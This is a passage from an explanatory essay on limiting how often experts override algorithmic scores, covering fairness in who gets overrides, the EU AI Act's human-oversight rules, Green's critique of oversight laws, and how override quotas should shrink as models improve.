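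A limit can also apply in one direction only. The Casey Foundation's 15 per cent limit covers decisions to detain young people who scored for release, and there is no matching limit on decisions to release those who scored for detention. If the 15 per cent limit were strictly enforced, nobody would be detained because an officer had run out of overrides. Running out could still harm other people, such as a victim of someone the officer had wanted to detain.

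### Who gets the exceptions?

When overrides are scarce, experts may save them for people they like or easily sympathise with. Suppose two groups of equal size have equally good claims, and an expert with no quota makes 100 overrides in people's favour, 60 for the first group and 40 for the second. Under a quota of 20, the expert gives 16 to the first group and 4 to the second. The gap has shrunk from 20 overrides to 12, but someone in the first group is now four times as likely to get one as someone in the second, up from one and a half times.

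Unrestricted overrides carry the same danger on a larger scale. In American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*, one speaker warns that lenders who override too often may not apply their criteria uniformly to all applicants. The speaker adds that a lender may have a business reason to make more exceptions for some type of loan, but should make them on an equal basis.

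Even neutral-sounding reasons for an override can affect groups differently. The Casey Foundation points out that staff often detain a low-scoring child because a parent has no telephone or can't leave work, which could count against poor and single-parent families. Scoring forms can have the same problem. One used in Multnomah County, Oregon, added 7 points for having "no known community ties", on a scale where a total of 12 made a large difference. The county found that this counted heavily against Latino youths who didn't want to reveal where their undocumented parents lived, and it cut the factor to 3 points. A strict quota on overrides would have made it harder for officers to correct the original form's scores.

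The remedy is to compare people with similar scores and check both who gets overrides and how those overrides turn out. If experts were equally likely to choose either group in the example, a split of 16 to 4 or worse in the first group's favour would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. A split of 13 to 7 could easily be luck, so a small office would need to combine several months of overrides. A manager can also read the written reasons with the names removed.

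### Laws that require a person who can override

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) lists several laws that require human involvement in decisions. European data-protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions that rely on facial recognition.

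The European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment and credit scoring, to design them so that overseers can, as appropriate and proportionate, decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse the output. This requirement was originally due to apply to these systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit, so an organisation needs to check which date is in force for its system.

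A hard quota is difficult to reconcile with Article 14, because someone who has used up the month's overrides can no longer reverse an output, however wrong it looks. A limit that triggers a review fits better. Experts could make their first few overrides alone and then need a colleague's agreement, much as call workers in Allegheny County need a supervisor to set aside a mandatory flag. Experts would still be able to override if the colleague is available in time and doesn't routinely refuse. Sales forecasts and stock orders generally fall outside these rules, so a retailer has more freedom to set a hard quota.

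Green doubts that such laws protect people. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, meaning that a person exercises judgement when the algorithm produces an answer. He finds that most research suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight described in these policies. He also finds that because the policies are written as if they can, governments feel safe adopting faulty or controversial algorithms, and agencies and vendors can blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

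His first point needs some qualification. The Allegheny County workers overrode the score more often when it was wrong, because they could look up what the computer had missed. But they still accepted more than half of the flags caused by data errors, so they only partly protected families.

Green's argument weakens the legal objection to a quota, since an unlimited right to override may be worth less than it appears. But it is not an argument for quotas. He says a government should not use an untrustworthy algorithm at all, even with human oversight. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using it. A test of recorded intentions could supply some of that evidence. If it showed that staff couldn't recognise the model's mistakes, neither free overrides nor a quota would make a bad model acceptable.

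### As models improve

A number that suits this year's model may be too high for the next. For yes/no predictions with equal costs, experts can't make more right overrides than the model makes mistakes. Even someone who found every mistake would lose accuracy overall if the wrong overrides outnumbered them. So

highest override rate that could pay = 2 × model's error rate

An override rate of 15 per cent can improve accuracy only if the model is wrong in more than 7.5 per cent of cases. If the model is right 98 per cent of the time, the override rate must be below 4 per cent to improve accuracy, even for an expert who catches every error. An organisation that keeps an old limit through several new versions of its model may therefore permit more overrides than could improve accuracy.

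When an organisation updates its model, it can still use its old override records. It can run the new model on the old cases and drop the intended overrides that match the new model's predictions. The hit rate among the rest gives a first estimate of the new quota. This estimate still needs a live test, because experts may react differently once they see the new model's predictions.

Forecasting contests are one way to track how models compare with skilled people. The forecasting site Metaculus has had teams of professional forecasters and teams of bots answer the same questions, and the professionals did clearly better in the early rounds.

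Professional forecasters are unusually good at weighing public facts. When bots can match them, experts have a weaker case for overriding a model on the grounds that they weigh the same facts better. An organisation that mostly records this reason for overrides should expect to cut its quota as its model improves.

Such a contest between professionals and bots can't show how much private information is worth, because the teams forecast largely on public events that both can read about. Neither has the kind of information that comes from speaking to a caller or examining a patient. To measure the value of that information, Metaculus would need questions on which some forecasters had inside knowledge. The contest also doesn't show whether the professionals could improve the bots' forecasts by changing a few of them, because the two teams forecast separately. To test that, Metaculus would have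 to show the professionals the bots' forecasts and let them change a small number.

Better models may also reduce experts' private information. If the Colorado model could use the text of each call, the social workers would lose their main advantage over it, even if it weighed the other facts no better. They would need overrides mainly for what isn't written down, such as a caller's hesitation before answering.
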